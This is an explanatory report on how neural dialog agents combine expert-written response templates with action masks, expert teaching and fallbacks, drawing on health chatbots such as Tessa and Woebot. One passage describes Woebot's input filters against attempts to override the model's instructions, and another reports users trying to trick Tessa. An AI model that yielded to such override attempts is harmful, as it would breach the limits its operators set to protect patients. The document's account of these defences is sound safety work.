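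Williams and colleagues wrote no mask for these agents because any question could sensibly follow any other. They also wrote no tracking code, so the whole advantage came from learning. The network still chose only from texts that the support staff had written, so it could send customers the wrong text but not an unapproved one.

The researchers also used the old rules to generate artificial conversations in which the customer always gives an expected reply. Adding 325 of these to the training data greatly improved the account agent, probably because its flow chart was large and the 56 real training conversations covered little of it. The password agent, which had 422 real training conversations, gained less from 75 artificial ones.

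This experiment is a limited test of live service because the customers had been talking to the old rule-based system, so nobody saw how they would have reacted to the HCN's choices. The HCN's designers also judged which actions were correct, though their tie-breaking rule worked against the HCN.

### Placing phone calls

The phone agent is a better test of what a mask adds to reinforcement learning. It had 14 actions, and its mask ruled out impossible ones, such as placing a call before the agent had found a number. When Williams and colleagues removed the mask, the agent learned more slowly from simulated callers. They give no figures, but the result is consistent with the voice dialer experiment, in which rules also made learning faster.

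Example dialogs also helped. Williams and Zweig wrote 21 of them, with an average of seven turns, and tested the agent on each after training it on others. After training on one dialog, the agent got 70% of the turns right. After training on 20, it got more than 90% of turns and nearly half of whole dialogs right. Agents that started reinforcement learning without examples sometimes failed to discover a necessary sequence of actions even after 10,000 simulated calls.

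The example dialogs also gave the expert who wrote them some control over later learning. After each step of reinforcement learning, the program checked whether the agent still reproduced every example and, if not, retrained it on the examples until it did. An expert who spots a mistake can therefore add a corrected dialog at any time, and retraining the phone agent took less than a second. Unlike a mask, which applies to every conversation, this check covers only the exact conversations in the examples.

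### Later Hybrid Code Networks

The HCN's bag of words and average of word vectors both ignore word order, so they are the same for "I take A, not B" and "I take B, not A". In *Hierarchical Hybrid Code Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Liang and Yang (2018) added a recurrent network that processes each message as a series of words and characters. This helps it recognize proper nouns and misspelled words, which would be useful for the names of medicines. They also used a neural network to select relevant domain knowledge, and they reported better results on the DSTC2 dialogs.

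Marek (2019), in *Hybrid Code Networks using a convolutional neural network as an input layer*, tried a network that detects short patterns of neighboring words. It got 58.9% of turns right on Task6, compared with 57.6% for the best of Marek's agents with the original kind of input, but only 0.5% of whole dialogs. Marek couldn't reproduce the 1.9% of dialogs that Williams and colleagues had reported, and got 0.4% from a similar agent. Part of the difference may come from the data, as Marek lists about 3,200 training dialogs for Task6, twice as many as the 1,618 in the 2017 paper. Marek also lists the original HCN as getting 55.6% of turns and 1.9% of dialogs right, but these figures come from two versions of it, one without a mask and one with.

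Despite such low scores, *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) called the HCN the best model reported for the original Task6 data. An extended HCN, described in *Extensions to hybrid code networks for FAIR dialog dataset* (2019), replaced some of the hand-written components with learned ones and got everything right on the artificial dialogs of a later competition, DSTC6.

Other researchers wanted people without programming skills to be able to supply rules. In *Nudging Neural Conversational Model with Domain Knowledge* (2018), human teachers wrote rules in ordinary language, which improved the model's performance on three sets of dialogs. Models with little training data often pick up accidental patterns instead of meaningful ones, and the method addresses this weakness. As the word "nudging" suggests, such rules influence a model's choices, whereas a mask can exclude an action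 completely.

Pichl and colleagues generated the mask automatically for their Alquist chatbot. A designer drew each short dialog in a graphical editor, with nodes for the bot's responses and the user's possible messages. A program then trained a separate HCN for each drawing and generated a mask meant to forbid any response that didn't directly follow the previous one in the drawing. The team could edit this mask by hand but rarely did. Dialog designers needed no programming experience, but programmers still had to write code for tasks such as looking up a director's name.

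A team of four covered 27 topics in this way. The year before, a team of five took longer to cover only 17 because they had to write all the logic for choosing responses by hand. Alquist chatted about subjects such as films and books, so the comparison shows that the method saved labor, but not how safe it would be in medicine.

### Approved wording and enforced conditions

The template list guarantees the wording of an HCN's replies, because even a network with random weights could send only texts from the list. This guarantee doesn't require a mask, and the customer-support agents had it without one. It doesn't cover the values that the code inserts into the slots. An expert can approve "Your appointment is on [date]" without seeing the dates that will appear there, so somebody also has to check the database and the code.

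The mask guarantees that the agent sends a reply only when the recorded facts meet that reply's conditions. If the mask allows "Leave out the missed dose of A" only when the tracking code has recorded medicine A and at least 12 hours, the agent can't send that sentence earlier, however badly it was trained. But the mask doesn't protect against facts that the code has recorded wrongly. For the restaurant tasks, Williams and colleagues found values by matching words against a list. A medical agent that did the same might record medicine A when a user types "I've stopped taking A".

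A mask whose rules depend on what the agent said last can also enforce an order, as Alquist's mask was meant to do. Each added rule leaves the network less to decide. If the mask allows only one action at every turn, the agent follows a fixed script and the network's probabilities have no effect. If it allows several, the agent may not pick the best one.

Subject experts can write the templates themselves, and Williams and Zweig expected them to write the example dialogs too. But a programmer still has to write the mask, just as with the rules of the voice dialer.

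## How is an expert's dialog tree turned into a neural agent?

Conversation Learner, a tool that Microsoft researchers described in 2020, builds a Hybrid Code Network from an expert's dialog tree. It generates the example dialogs and action masks, so the expert doesn't have to write the dialogs or have a programmer write the masks. Microsoft advertised it in *Project Conversation Learner* as a way for business owners and subject experts to contribute to an agent without prior knowledge of machine learning.

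### From a tree to training dialogs

The conversion that Shukla and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. The expert draws a tree in a drag-and-drop program, such as Microsoft's Power Virtual Agents.
2. The program exports the tree as a file, which Conversation Learner imports.
3. A converter takes every possible walk through the tree and writes a training dialog for each one.
4. The converter turns the rules for moving from one node to the next into action masks.
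5. The tool adds every different text in the tree to the HCN's list of action templates. It then trains the recurrent network to pick the right template at each turn of the training dialogs.

The missed-dose tree has six walks, one for each row of its table. The fourth walk, about a dose of medicine A that is at least 12 hours late, would give the network four examples of a right action:

| What the user has answered so far | Right action |
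|---|---|
| Nothing | "What is your question about?" |
| Missed dose | "Which medicine?" |
| Missed dose, A | "How many hours late?" |
| Missed dose, A, 12 and more | "Leave out the missed dose of A." |

The six walks contain 20 such examples in total. The opening question appears in six of them, the questions about the medicine and the hours appear in four each, and each answer appears in only one.

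The two nodes that ask about hours have the same text, so they become a single action. The network therefore has to keep track of the medicine to select the right answer after that question. Training helps it do this by adjusting the weights after each dialog using the errors from all the dialog's turns, so a mistake in the final answer can change what the network retains from earlier turns.

If the masks copied every link in the tree exactly, the converted agent would be as rigid as the tree. Shukla and colleagues don't say how strict their masks were, but they report that the agent could handle unexpected moves between nodes, so the masks must have left it some freedom. An expert who relies on the masks for safety would need to check which conditions they enforce.

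A single training dialog per walk also gives the network little variety. *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2021) reports getting more variety by writing several outlines for each path through a flowchart and having people rephrase them.

### How the number of walks grows

In a plain tree, every walk ends at a different node, so there are never more walks than nodes. Experts often let branches rejoin, however, because otherwise they would have to copy everything that follows. The number of walks can then grow much faster than the drawing. If W(v) is the number of walks that start at node v, then

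W(v) = Σ W(u)

where the sum runs over every link from v, and u is the node at the other end of the link. At a final node, W is 1.

A yes/no question doubles the number of walks when both answers lead to the same next node. If an expert draws ten such questions in a row, followed by one closing text, the drawing has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, walks. Twenty questions would give more than a million. If a clinic put three such questions in front of the missed-dose tree, the tree would grow from 10 nodes to 13, but the number of walks would rise from 6 to 48.

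If a converter used fewer walks, the network might not learn which answer a later text depends on. In the example with ten questions, two walks cover every link: one where the user always answers "yes" and one where the user always answers "no". But all ten answers are the same within each walk, so the network could not learn from these two dialogs that a later text depended only on the seventh answer.

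Loops make a complete set of walks impossible. Suppose the missed-dose agent finishes each answer by asking whether the user has another question, and "yes" leads back to the start. There are 6 walks for users who ask one question, 36 for those who ask two and 216 for those who ask three, so the converter would never finish without a limit. Shukla and colleagues call the set of walks exhaustive but don't explain how their converter handles loops. The problem arises in practice, as the travel-reimbursement graph of Väth and colleagues has loops and up to 14 links from a single node.

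One solution is to sample dialogs. In *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning with Synthesized Data for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking*, Campagna, Foryciarz and colleagues (2020) generated training dialogs for tasks such as booking hotels and trains. Their program kept a fixed number of unfinished dialogs, extended them with randomly chosen turns and stopped at a maximum length. It produced about 6,600 to 14,100 dialogs per task.

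Random sampling can miss rare but important walks. If only one of the 1,024 walks leads to a warning, 1,000 random walks have about a 38% chance of missing it. An expert in a sensitive domain would therefore want to list the walks that the training data must include.

### Turning the agent back into a tree

Conversation Learner can also turn a revised agent back into a dialog tree, which the expert can inspect and edit in the original drawing program. The converter does this by merging the training dialogs into a single graph. *Conversation Graph* (2020) describes a similar algorithm that joins identical nodes and records how often each link occurs in the dialogs.

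The result depends on which nodes the program treats as identical. If it merged the six missed-dose dialogs by text alone, the two questions about hours would become one node, and "Under 12" would lead from that node to both the advice for medicine A and the advice for medicine B. To keep the two questions separate, the program has to take into account what the user has already said.

Merging can also create walks that no training dialog contains. The two dialogs that cover all the links between ten yes/no questions would merge into a graph with all 1,024 possible walks. *Conversation Graph* deliberately uses these new walks as additional training data, but an expert might not want all of them.

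The new tree shows what the network was trained on, which may differ from what the network does. An expert can use the tree to find a wrong or missing training example. But the network may still pick the wrong text when a user phrases something in a new way. The tree would not reveal this, so experts also have to look at real conversations.

### Correcting conversations instead of the model

Conversation Learner lets experts correct the agent through machine teaching. According to *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), research in this field tries to make the people who train models more productive, while machine learning research tries to improve the algorithms. The paper compares the teacher to a programmer, who fixes a program by inspecting it, editing the code, compiling it and testing it. The teacher likewise inspects the model's behavior, edits or adds examples and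 other knowledge, retrains the model and tests it.

*Demonstration of interactive teaching for end-to-end dialog control with hybrid code networks* (Williams and Liden, 2017) shows an early version of the interface. In one example, a user asks a weather agent to search for sushi restaurants, and the agent replies with a forecast. The teacher opens the recorded conversation, where each of the agent's replies has a drop-down menu of the available actions. None of them fits, so the teacher types a new one, "Sorry, I can't help with that". The program discards the rest of the conversation, saves the corrected part and retrains the agent.

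Teachers could also play the user and correct the agent during the conversation. When a teacher ordered a "medium pizza with olives", the agent recognized the size but missed the topping. The teacher marked "olives" as a topping, and the interface listed the possible actions with their scores. Actions that the mask ruled out, such as asking for the size again, appeared as "disqualified".

In Conversation Learner, experts can correct the agent by fixing a value it extracted wrongly, choosing a different action, or writing a new action template. When there are many recorded conversations, the tool ranks them by how much a correction is likely to help.

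The expert still controls the agent's wording, since any new text comes from the expert. A new answer, such as one about a missed dose, has no link in the original tree, so the expert also has to decide when the mask should forbid it. Retraining may also change the agent's behavior elsewhere, because all its decisions depend on the same weights.

### The customer-support case study

Shukla and colleagues tested Conversation Learner on Microsoft's text-based customer-support service. Subject experts had written its rules and updated them regularly. The researchers chose three of the service's hundreds of topics: language settings, fonts and sign-in problems. They converted the rules for these topics into an HCN, then replayed the customers' messages from 3,000 real conversations to both the HCN and the original rule-based agent. Where the agents' replies differed, people judged which conversation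 was better without knowing which agent had produced it.

The researchers then added 3 to 5 teaching examples and repeated the comparison:

| Converted agent compared with the rules | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2,749 (91.63%) | 2,562 (85.4%) |
| Better | 136 (4.53%) | 414 (13.8%) |
| Worse | 115 (3.83%) | 24 (0.81%) |

Before teaching, the converted agent was about as good as the rules. It did better in 21 more conversations than the rules did, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the two were equally good. The high share of identical results is unsurprising because most customers gave the replies the experts had expected.

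The conversion may have lost some useful parts of the original service. Shukla and colleagues suggest the rules did better than the converted agent where programmers had added special code, such as code to clean up or rewrite a customer's message. An expert who converts a working agent can't assume the new one will keep every such detail.

After teaching, the converted agent did better far more often than chance could explain. But the researchers picked the teaching examples from transcripts with common problems, such as customers who changed the subject, repeated themselves or asked follow-up questions. They don't say whether these transcripts were among the 3,000 in the test, but they probably were, because they mention no other collection and no separate test set.

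The network must have applied the corrections to other customers rather than just memorizing them, because the researchers taught it at most five conversations and it then did better than the rules in 278 more conversations than before. The choice of examples could still inflate the result. If the researchers found the most common problems in the test conversations and fixed those, the test measures how well teaching repairs known problems. New customers would probably have many of the same problems, but perhaps not as often.

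The comparison was also uneven because the converted agent received corrections while the rules stayed the same. The people who wrote the rules might have fixed some of these problems too if they had seen the same transcripts. Some of the improvement may also have come from new replies that the teachers wrote, which the rules didn't have. A fairer test would be to correct both the rules and the agent using one month's conversations, then compare them on the next month's.

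The test also did not show whether more customers solved their problems. Like the earlier HCN test, it used conversations with the old agent, so each comparison stopped when the two agents first gave different replies.

### Teaching with separate test dialogs

Later experiments with the same teaching tool used separate test dialogs. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SOLOIST*, trained a language model on 10 dialogs for each of four tasks. They then compared two ways of adding five more: a person corrected five of the agent's own failed conversations, or the researchers added five randomly chosen dialogs that experts had fully labeled. They tested the results on 100 or 200 other dialogs per task:

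| Task | Success before | With 5 random dialogs | With 5 corrected dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 19.0% | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Trains | 58.1% | 57.6% | 63.6% |
| Hotels | 22.5% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Restaurants | 10.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Corrected dialogs helped more than random ones in every task, although for hotels they only avoided a decline. They also took less work. For restaurants, the researchers estimated 61 edits for the corrected dialogs and 396 for the random ones, counting a rewritten reply as ten edits.

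Teaching helped much less when the agent had already learned from a dialog flow. In *SYNERGY*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of model on dialogs generated from an expert's flow and a database. Their main score was the average of two task-completion measures plus a measure of how closely the wording matched human replies. Without any real conversations, the agents scored between 79.1 and 87.2. Five corrected dialogs added only 1.5 to 2.1 points.

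This suggests that a few corrections won't bring a similar improvement everywhere, though it doesn't contradict the customer-support results, because the tasks and measures were different. These agents show that teaching can work on new conversations, but they generate their responses freely, so they don't offer the fixed wording of an HCN.

### Drawing dependencies instead of a complete tree

In *Predictable and Adaptive Goal-oriented Dialog Policy Generation*, Le, Siddique and colleagues ask the expert to draw a dependency graph instead of a complete conversation. The graph shows only which steps have to come before others. A program uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of the steps within these limits.

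In the pizza example, one group of slots holds the type, size, crust and toppings. The agent has to fill the whole group before it can move on and confirm the order. Customer reviews and a coupon are optional, so the agent can learn to offer them only to users who are likely to want them.

A small dependency graph can describe many conversations. If an expert sets no order for four questions, the agent can ask them in 24 different orders. To teach Conversation Learner all 24 orders with a flow, the expert would have to draw each one.

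Le and colleagues write that the graph restricts the agent's actions, but their program enforces the graph through negative rewards, like the penalties that Williams rejected, so the agent has to learn to avoid violations. In their movie-booking experiment, the share of conversations with a violation fell quickly, and faster than for a learner without the graph. Learning this way may be acceptable for an agent that takes pizza orders, but a medical agent would need a mask. A programmer could build one from the same graph, since the program already identifies every action that violates it.

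The researchers tested their agent on 2,500 simulated conversations per task with users who differed in traits such as concern for privacy and interest in discounts. Its success rate was 22.69% higher than the other learner's for movies and 23.77% higher for pizza. For movies, it reached 30% success after tens of training conversations, while the other learner needed thousands.

But the simulator favored agents that followed the graph, because each violation made the simulated user 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to leave. Real users might not mind if an agent mentioned a coupon at the wrong moment. The experiment therefore shows that the graph helps an agent learn the expert's rules quickly, but it doesn't show whether those rules are good for users.

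### What became of Conversation Learner

Microsoft released Conversation Learner in 2018 as an experimental project. In its *Cognitive Research Technologies Terms of Use* (2019), Microsoft told customers not to use such previews for personal data or other data with stricter compliance requirements. A clinic therefore couldn't have used it for conversations with patients.

Researchers continued to use the teaching interface. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes an experiment in which 10 corrected dialogs helped a restaurant agent handle new kinds of information. The experiment used 50 other dialogs for testing.

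Microsoft archived the tool's code in November 2023. The sample agents depend on LUIS, a Microsoft service that extracts intents and values from text. According to Microsoft Azure, the company retired LUIS as of March 31, 2026, and all requests to it now fail, so the samples no longer work as published.

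## What happens when users say things the expert did not foresee?

An agent limited to approved responses can handle only the situations its expert wrote for, but users can type anything. Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, who design chatbots for health counseling, describe scripted chatbots as highly controlled but repetitive and hard to extend.

### Misreadings, gaps and tailored replies

An agent with approved responses can fail an unexpected message in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

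In a misreading, the right response exists but the agent doesn't select it. A patient who types "never got round to my pill last night" should be asked "Which medicine?", but the missed-dose agent might classify the message as a question about doses. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from Tessa, whose replies were all prewritten at the time. When one user answered "No, sorry" to a request to take up a challenge, Tessa's reply began with "Great!"

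A gap occurs when the expert could have written a fitting response but didn't. For example, a patient who has taken two tablets of medicine A by mistake needs advice that the missed-dose tree doesn't contain. Tessa asked users to commit to "NO FAT TALK" but had no answer for a user who asked what that was.

Other users need a tailored reply that depends on too many details to prepare in advance. For instance, a patient may have missed both A and B. The six answers in the missed-dose tree make 15 possible pairs. If any two of the 123 nodes in the travel-reimbursement graph of Väth and colleagues could matter at once, an expert would have to consider 7,503 pairs. Frightened or ashamed users also need tailored replies. A prepared "I'm sorry to hear that" may be kind, but it doesn't show that the agent has understood what happened.

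If the agent still has to pick from the same texts, a better language model fixes only the misreadings. It may detect more often that no text fits, but an expert still has to write the missing text, and a tailored reply requires either a person or free generation. The kind of teaching Conversation Learner offered can correct misreadings and add missing texts, but usually only after a user has run into the problem.

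### A wrong answer that breaks no rule

An action mask can give a wrong response a high probability when a user says something the expert did not foresee. Suppose a patient tells the missed-dose agent, "I took two tablets of A this morning by mistake". The tracking code records medicine A. The network's training data included no such message, so it gives only 0.12 to "How many hours late?" and 0.03 to the answer about side effects. The other 0.85 goes to actions that the mask forbids because the medicine is already recorded, the hours are not, and the patient hasn't asked about doses. Renormalization then raises the probability of "How many hours late?" to 0.12 / 0.15, or 0.80.

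The patient is thinking of the double dose and replies "about 3 hours ago". The code has now stored medicine A and a number under 12, so the mask allows the matching answer. The agent then tells a patient who has already taken two tablets to take another one.

In this conversation, the recorded facts met the conditions for each text, so no rule failed, but the mask couldn't check whether the text answered the patient's question. A network without a mask can also pick an unsuitable text when no text fits, but renormalizing the probabilities after masking makes the choice look more certain.

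Developers can prevent such errors by adding a fallback action for cases where nothing else fits and making sure that the mask always allows it. The network also needs examples in which the fallback is the right choice. Dialogs generated from an expert's tree contain none because they never leave the tree, so someone has to collect or invent messages that the tree doesn't cover.

### Fallbacks

The simplest fallback is to ask the user to rephrase. This can help when the agent has misunderstood, because the new wording may be closer to the training examples, but it doesn't help when the expert wrote no suitable response. One of Tessa's users said twice that they had a question. They got a message steering them back to the program and then a list of commands, and they eventually left with an insult. It makes sense to ask the user to rephrase once and then try something else.

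The agent can also show its best guesses together with a "none of these" option. If it had asked the patient with the double dose to choose between "I missed a dose", "I have side effects" and "None of these", the patient could have stopped the error before any advice appeared. Each click on "none of these" shows the expert where a text may be missing. However, users have to recognize that no option fits, which is difficult for people new to a subject.

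A language model that picks among prepared texts also needs a way to decline. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline in its Decision Index. The index also checks whether a model makes the same choice when the options are reordered or reworded. Experts would find it hard to trust an agent that sent a different text because the list was in a different order.

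Handing the user over to a person covers the most cases, since a nurse can respond to messages the expert did not foresee and can also tailor the reply. But the service has to employ that nurse. According to Michigan Public, NEDA promoted Tessa while closing a helpline it had run for more than 20 years, so Tessa's users were losing an obvious place to seek help.

When nobody is available, an agent can still give contact details. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. The chatbot told users at the start that it was not a crisis service and could not alert one. If it detected a risk, it gave them crisis contacts or ended the session.

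A message can also trigger a fallback by mistake. One user told Tessa that joining in negative talk about bodies was only "hurting myself". The phrase set off a crisis module that asked about suicidal thoughts, and the conversation looped until the user gave up. Chan and colleagues kept the module because it might catch a real crisis, but they switched off less important triggers, such as "change the subject", which Tessa had treated as a command.

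### Choosing a confidence threshold

Many agents use a confidence threshold to decide when to fall back. If the best response has a probability below the threshold, the agent doesn't send it. The table below gives invented results for 100 messages to the missed-dose agent, with a nurse as the fallback.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sent to the nurse | Sent to the nurse although the agent was right |
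|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 5 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 1 | 50 | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents six wrong answers and adds 15 transfers, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents only four more wrong answers and adds another 20 transfers.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Let w be the number of transfers that a clinic would accept to prevent one wrong answer. If the agent's response is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p) · w on average and a transfer costs 1. The agent should therefore answer only if

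p > 1 − 1/w

The threshold is 0.80 for w = 5 and 0.95 for w = 20. An expert can choose a different w for each text, such as a low w for the list of common side effects and a high w for "Take the missed dose of B now, with food". Similarly, Williams's example agent asked again before deleting a message but not before saving one.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that responses with a probability of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. Masked probabilities often aren't, so a clinic should compare the threshold with the probability before masking. It should also use real conversations to check how often responses at each probability level are right. Test dialogs generated from the tree would make the agent look too reliable because they contain nothing the expert did not foresee.

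### Tessa's scripted replies

Tessa is best known for its 2023 diet advice, but its earlier record shows that prewritten replies can also do harm. Chan and colleagues, who designed its eating-disorder program, reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, mostly to find replies from Tessa that didn't fit. The most common problem was that Tessa couldn't understand or respond properly to user answers the team hadn't anticipated.

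Some of Tessa's worst replies were praise. When Tessa asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user gave "Don't eat" as a goal for healthy eating, and Tessa suggested a pat on the back. The team had written these replies for the answers it expected, for which they were harmless.

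The designers replaced most of the praise with neutral sentences and added separate replies for negative answers. The user who planned not to eat would now get thanks for thinking about the question. Because this reply is general enough to suit any answer, it no longer praises the plan but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't address it either.

To repair the program, seven reviewers spent at most 60 hours on transcripts over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings and the time to make the changes. They found only a few minor errors in 26,305 comments from March 10, 2020 onward. However, they were judging their own program, and they didn't measure whether they agreed with one another or whether users noticed the improvement.

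*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* says Tessa gave such replies because it was never truly rule-based, since it used an AI algorithm to detect the tone of a message. The designers' account suggests that the script was the cause instead. They had written one standard positive reply to the question about good qualities, and they used tone detection as part of the fix.

The company that operated Tessa later added generated answers. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, NEDA's chief executive said that replies were "off messaging" only 0.1% of the time in more than 25,000 messages. That is about 25 messages, during a week in which, she said, malicious users were trying to trick the chatbot. Even if NEDA's count is right, a busy service with a rate that low still sends harmful messages.

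NEDA also offered Tessa to people outside its intended audience. Chan and colleagues designed the program for women at risk of an eating disorder and excluded anyone who screened positive for one, although *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* describes the more than 700 volunteers in an earlier trial as having eating disorders. Michigan Public reports that NEDA promoted Tessa for people already struggling with eating disorders, so evidence from the trial might not have applied to them even if the script had stayed the same.

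### Scripted and generated replies in one trial

Woebot Health, which makes the therapy chatbot Woebot, compared the two kinds of reply directly. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in the fall of 2023. Both versions led users through the same exercises, such as questioning a negative thought, but rules determined Woebot's replies in one version, while a language model wrote parts of them in the other.

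| Result | Rules (79 people) | Generated (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that Woebot described correctly, according to the user | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Average satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Average score for the bond with Woebot at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of exchanges | 342 | 267 |

The generating version was much better at restating a user's problem in a way the user accepted, which suggests that prepared texts are a handicap when a reply must be tailored to the user. Yet users were about equally satisfied with both versions. They may not have noticed the difference. In the generating group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the other group, so if everyone picked one of the two, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generating version.

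The developers added checks on what went into and came out of the language model. One program screened every message for signs that users might harm themselves or others. When it found any, it withheld the message from the model and offered a list of helplines. Another program caught off-topic messages, including gibberish and attempts to override the model's instructions. Those instructions told the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, and further programs checked its text before the user saw it.

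After the trial, the researchers read all 2,207 generated texts and found none that broke the rules they had set, but four replies were undesirable. Three were in Spanish, after the user had typed a Spanish message. The fourth told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

A perfect score on 2,207 texts does not rule out rare violations. If one text in 1,000 broke the rules, the rate NEDA gave for Tessa, a review of that size would still find no violations about 11% of the time. The trial also excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year. Because the model was not supposed to give medical advice, its success is little evidence that a model could safely write advice on missed doses.

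The company's own staff ran the trial, which had too few participants to detect modest differences in satisfaction. The language model was also old, so a current model might be better at both following the rules and conversation.

Woebot's later closure is poor evidence for either side. The company retired the app on June 30, 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced. Aguilar (2025), a reporter for the health news site STAT, writes that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorization, which were a problem even before the company began working on generative AI. By her account, the app did not close because of users rejecting scripted replies.

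Scripted chatbots can also help people without sounding especially human. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term reductions in depression symptoms, but mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest randomized trial, students who used Woebot for two weeks improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more on a depression questionnaire than students who only received information. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot among members of the public who answered its survey. This probably overstates how satisfied users were overall, because people who dislike a chatbot may leave before they reach the survey.

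### How often language models guess

The main argument against free generation is that a language model may invent an answer when it doesn't know one. Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a test called AA-Omniscience, which covers fields including health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its replies were wrong.

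The rates for leading models differed widely in the fall of 2026. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
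| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high rate and still make few errors. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on about 12% of questions, which is still more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A model can also have a low rate and know little, since it will rarely guess if it declines nearly everything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same point with a model that always answers "I don't know" and so never makes an error.

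Another error-free model in that paper repeats a text that contains no errors, which is close to what an agent with approved responses does. Such an agent can't invent a dose, but it can still send a correct sentence to the wrong patient, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure that mistake.

The test conditions are also harsher than those in many real services. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose questions that are difficult for leading models and gave the models no search tools or documents. A clinic would normally supply its own guidance, so its agent should have to guess less. But patients usually can't tell a guess from a fact, so the clinic would need to measure how its agent behaves when the guidance has no answer.

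### The case for generated replies

Free generation has much wider coverage. The best model correctly answers 79% of the difficult questions in AA-Omniscience, which spans more subjects than any expert could prepare texts for. A generating agent could recognize the double dose as a new problem and tell the patient to call the clinic, even though nobody had written a branch for it.

The tendency to guess can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% shows that a leading model doesn't have to guess often.

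Some users value the conversation itself. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health. They described feeling deeply understood, getting a wide range of good advice, and working on problems through role-play and fiction. Some said the chatbot had changed their lives. Earlier studies had found that users of rule-based chatbots also appreciate a listener that is always available and doesn't judge them, but feeling deeply understood seemed to be new. The interviews can't show how common such experiences are, because people who had found generative AI useless or harmful would be less likely to keep using it.

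*The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, discusses a randomized trial by Heinz and colleagues with 210 patients. Patients who spent a month using a chatbot that generates its own replies improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial had no group with a scripted chatbot, so it doesn't show that generated replies work better than prepared ones.

*The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood launched Yara AI, a therapy app that generated its replies, and closed it the next year because he had decided it was too dangerous. This is one founder's judgment, but it is a reason not to treat the good results as settled.

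Restricting an agent to prepared replies also has drawbacks. Tessa praised users for plans that could harm them, and people who give up on an agent after several useless replies may not look for help elsewhere. An expert who compares a generated reply with an ideal prepared one will underestimate these drawbacks, because the realistic alternative for an unforeseen message is often a prepared text that fits badly or a request to rephrase.

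An agent can generate some of its sentences and use fixed text for others. In the Woebot trial, the language model could restate a problem in new words but couldn't give medical advice. A missed-dose agent could generate a sentence acknowledging the patient's worry about the double dose, then use fixed text to hand the patient over to a nurse. The clinic would still have to check the generated sentence, because even a sympathetic remark can go wrong, as the reply about the hangover did.

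## Why do these agents still ask questions a user does not need?

An agent may ask for facts the user has already given, even when an expert has foreseen the user's problem. In 2023, Väth and colleagues wrote that converted trees have no way to skip parts of a dialog that are irrelevant to the user. In 2024, Väth and colleagues extended this criticism to masked agents in general and added that the longer conversations can frustrate users who know the field. Neither paper explains the problem in detail, but it follows from how the conversion works.

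### How the conversion produces unneeded questions

Suppose a patient answers the missed-dose agent's opening question with "I missed medicine A, five hours ago". A strictly converted tree would still ask which medicine it was and how many hours had passed, just as the original tree would.

One reason is that each training dialog visits every node on a path in order. "Take the missed dose of A now" always comes after three separate answers, so there is no training example in which one message supplies all three facts.

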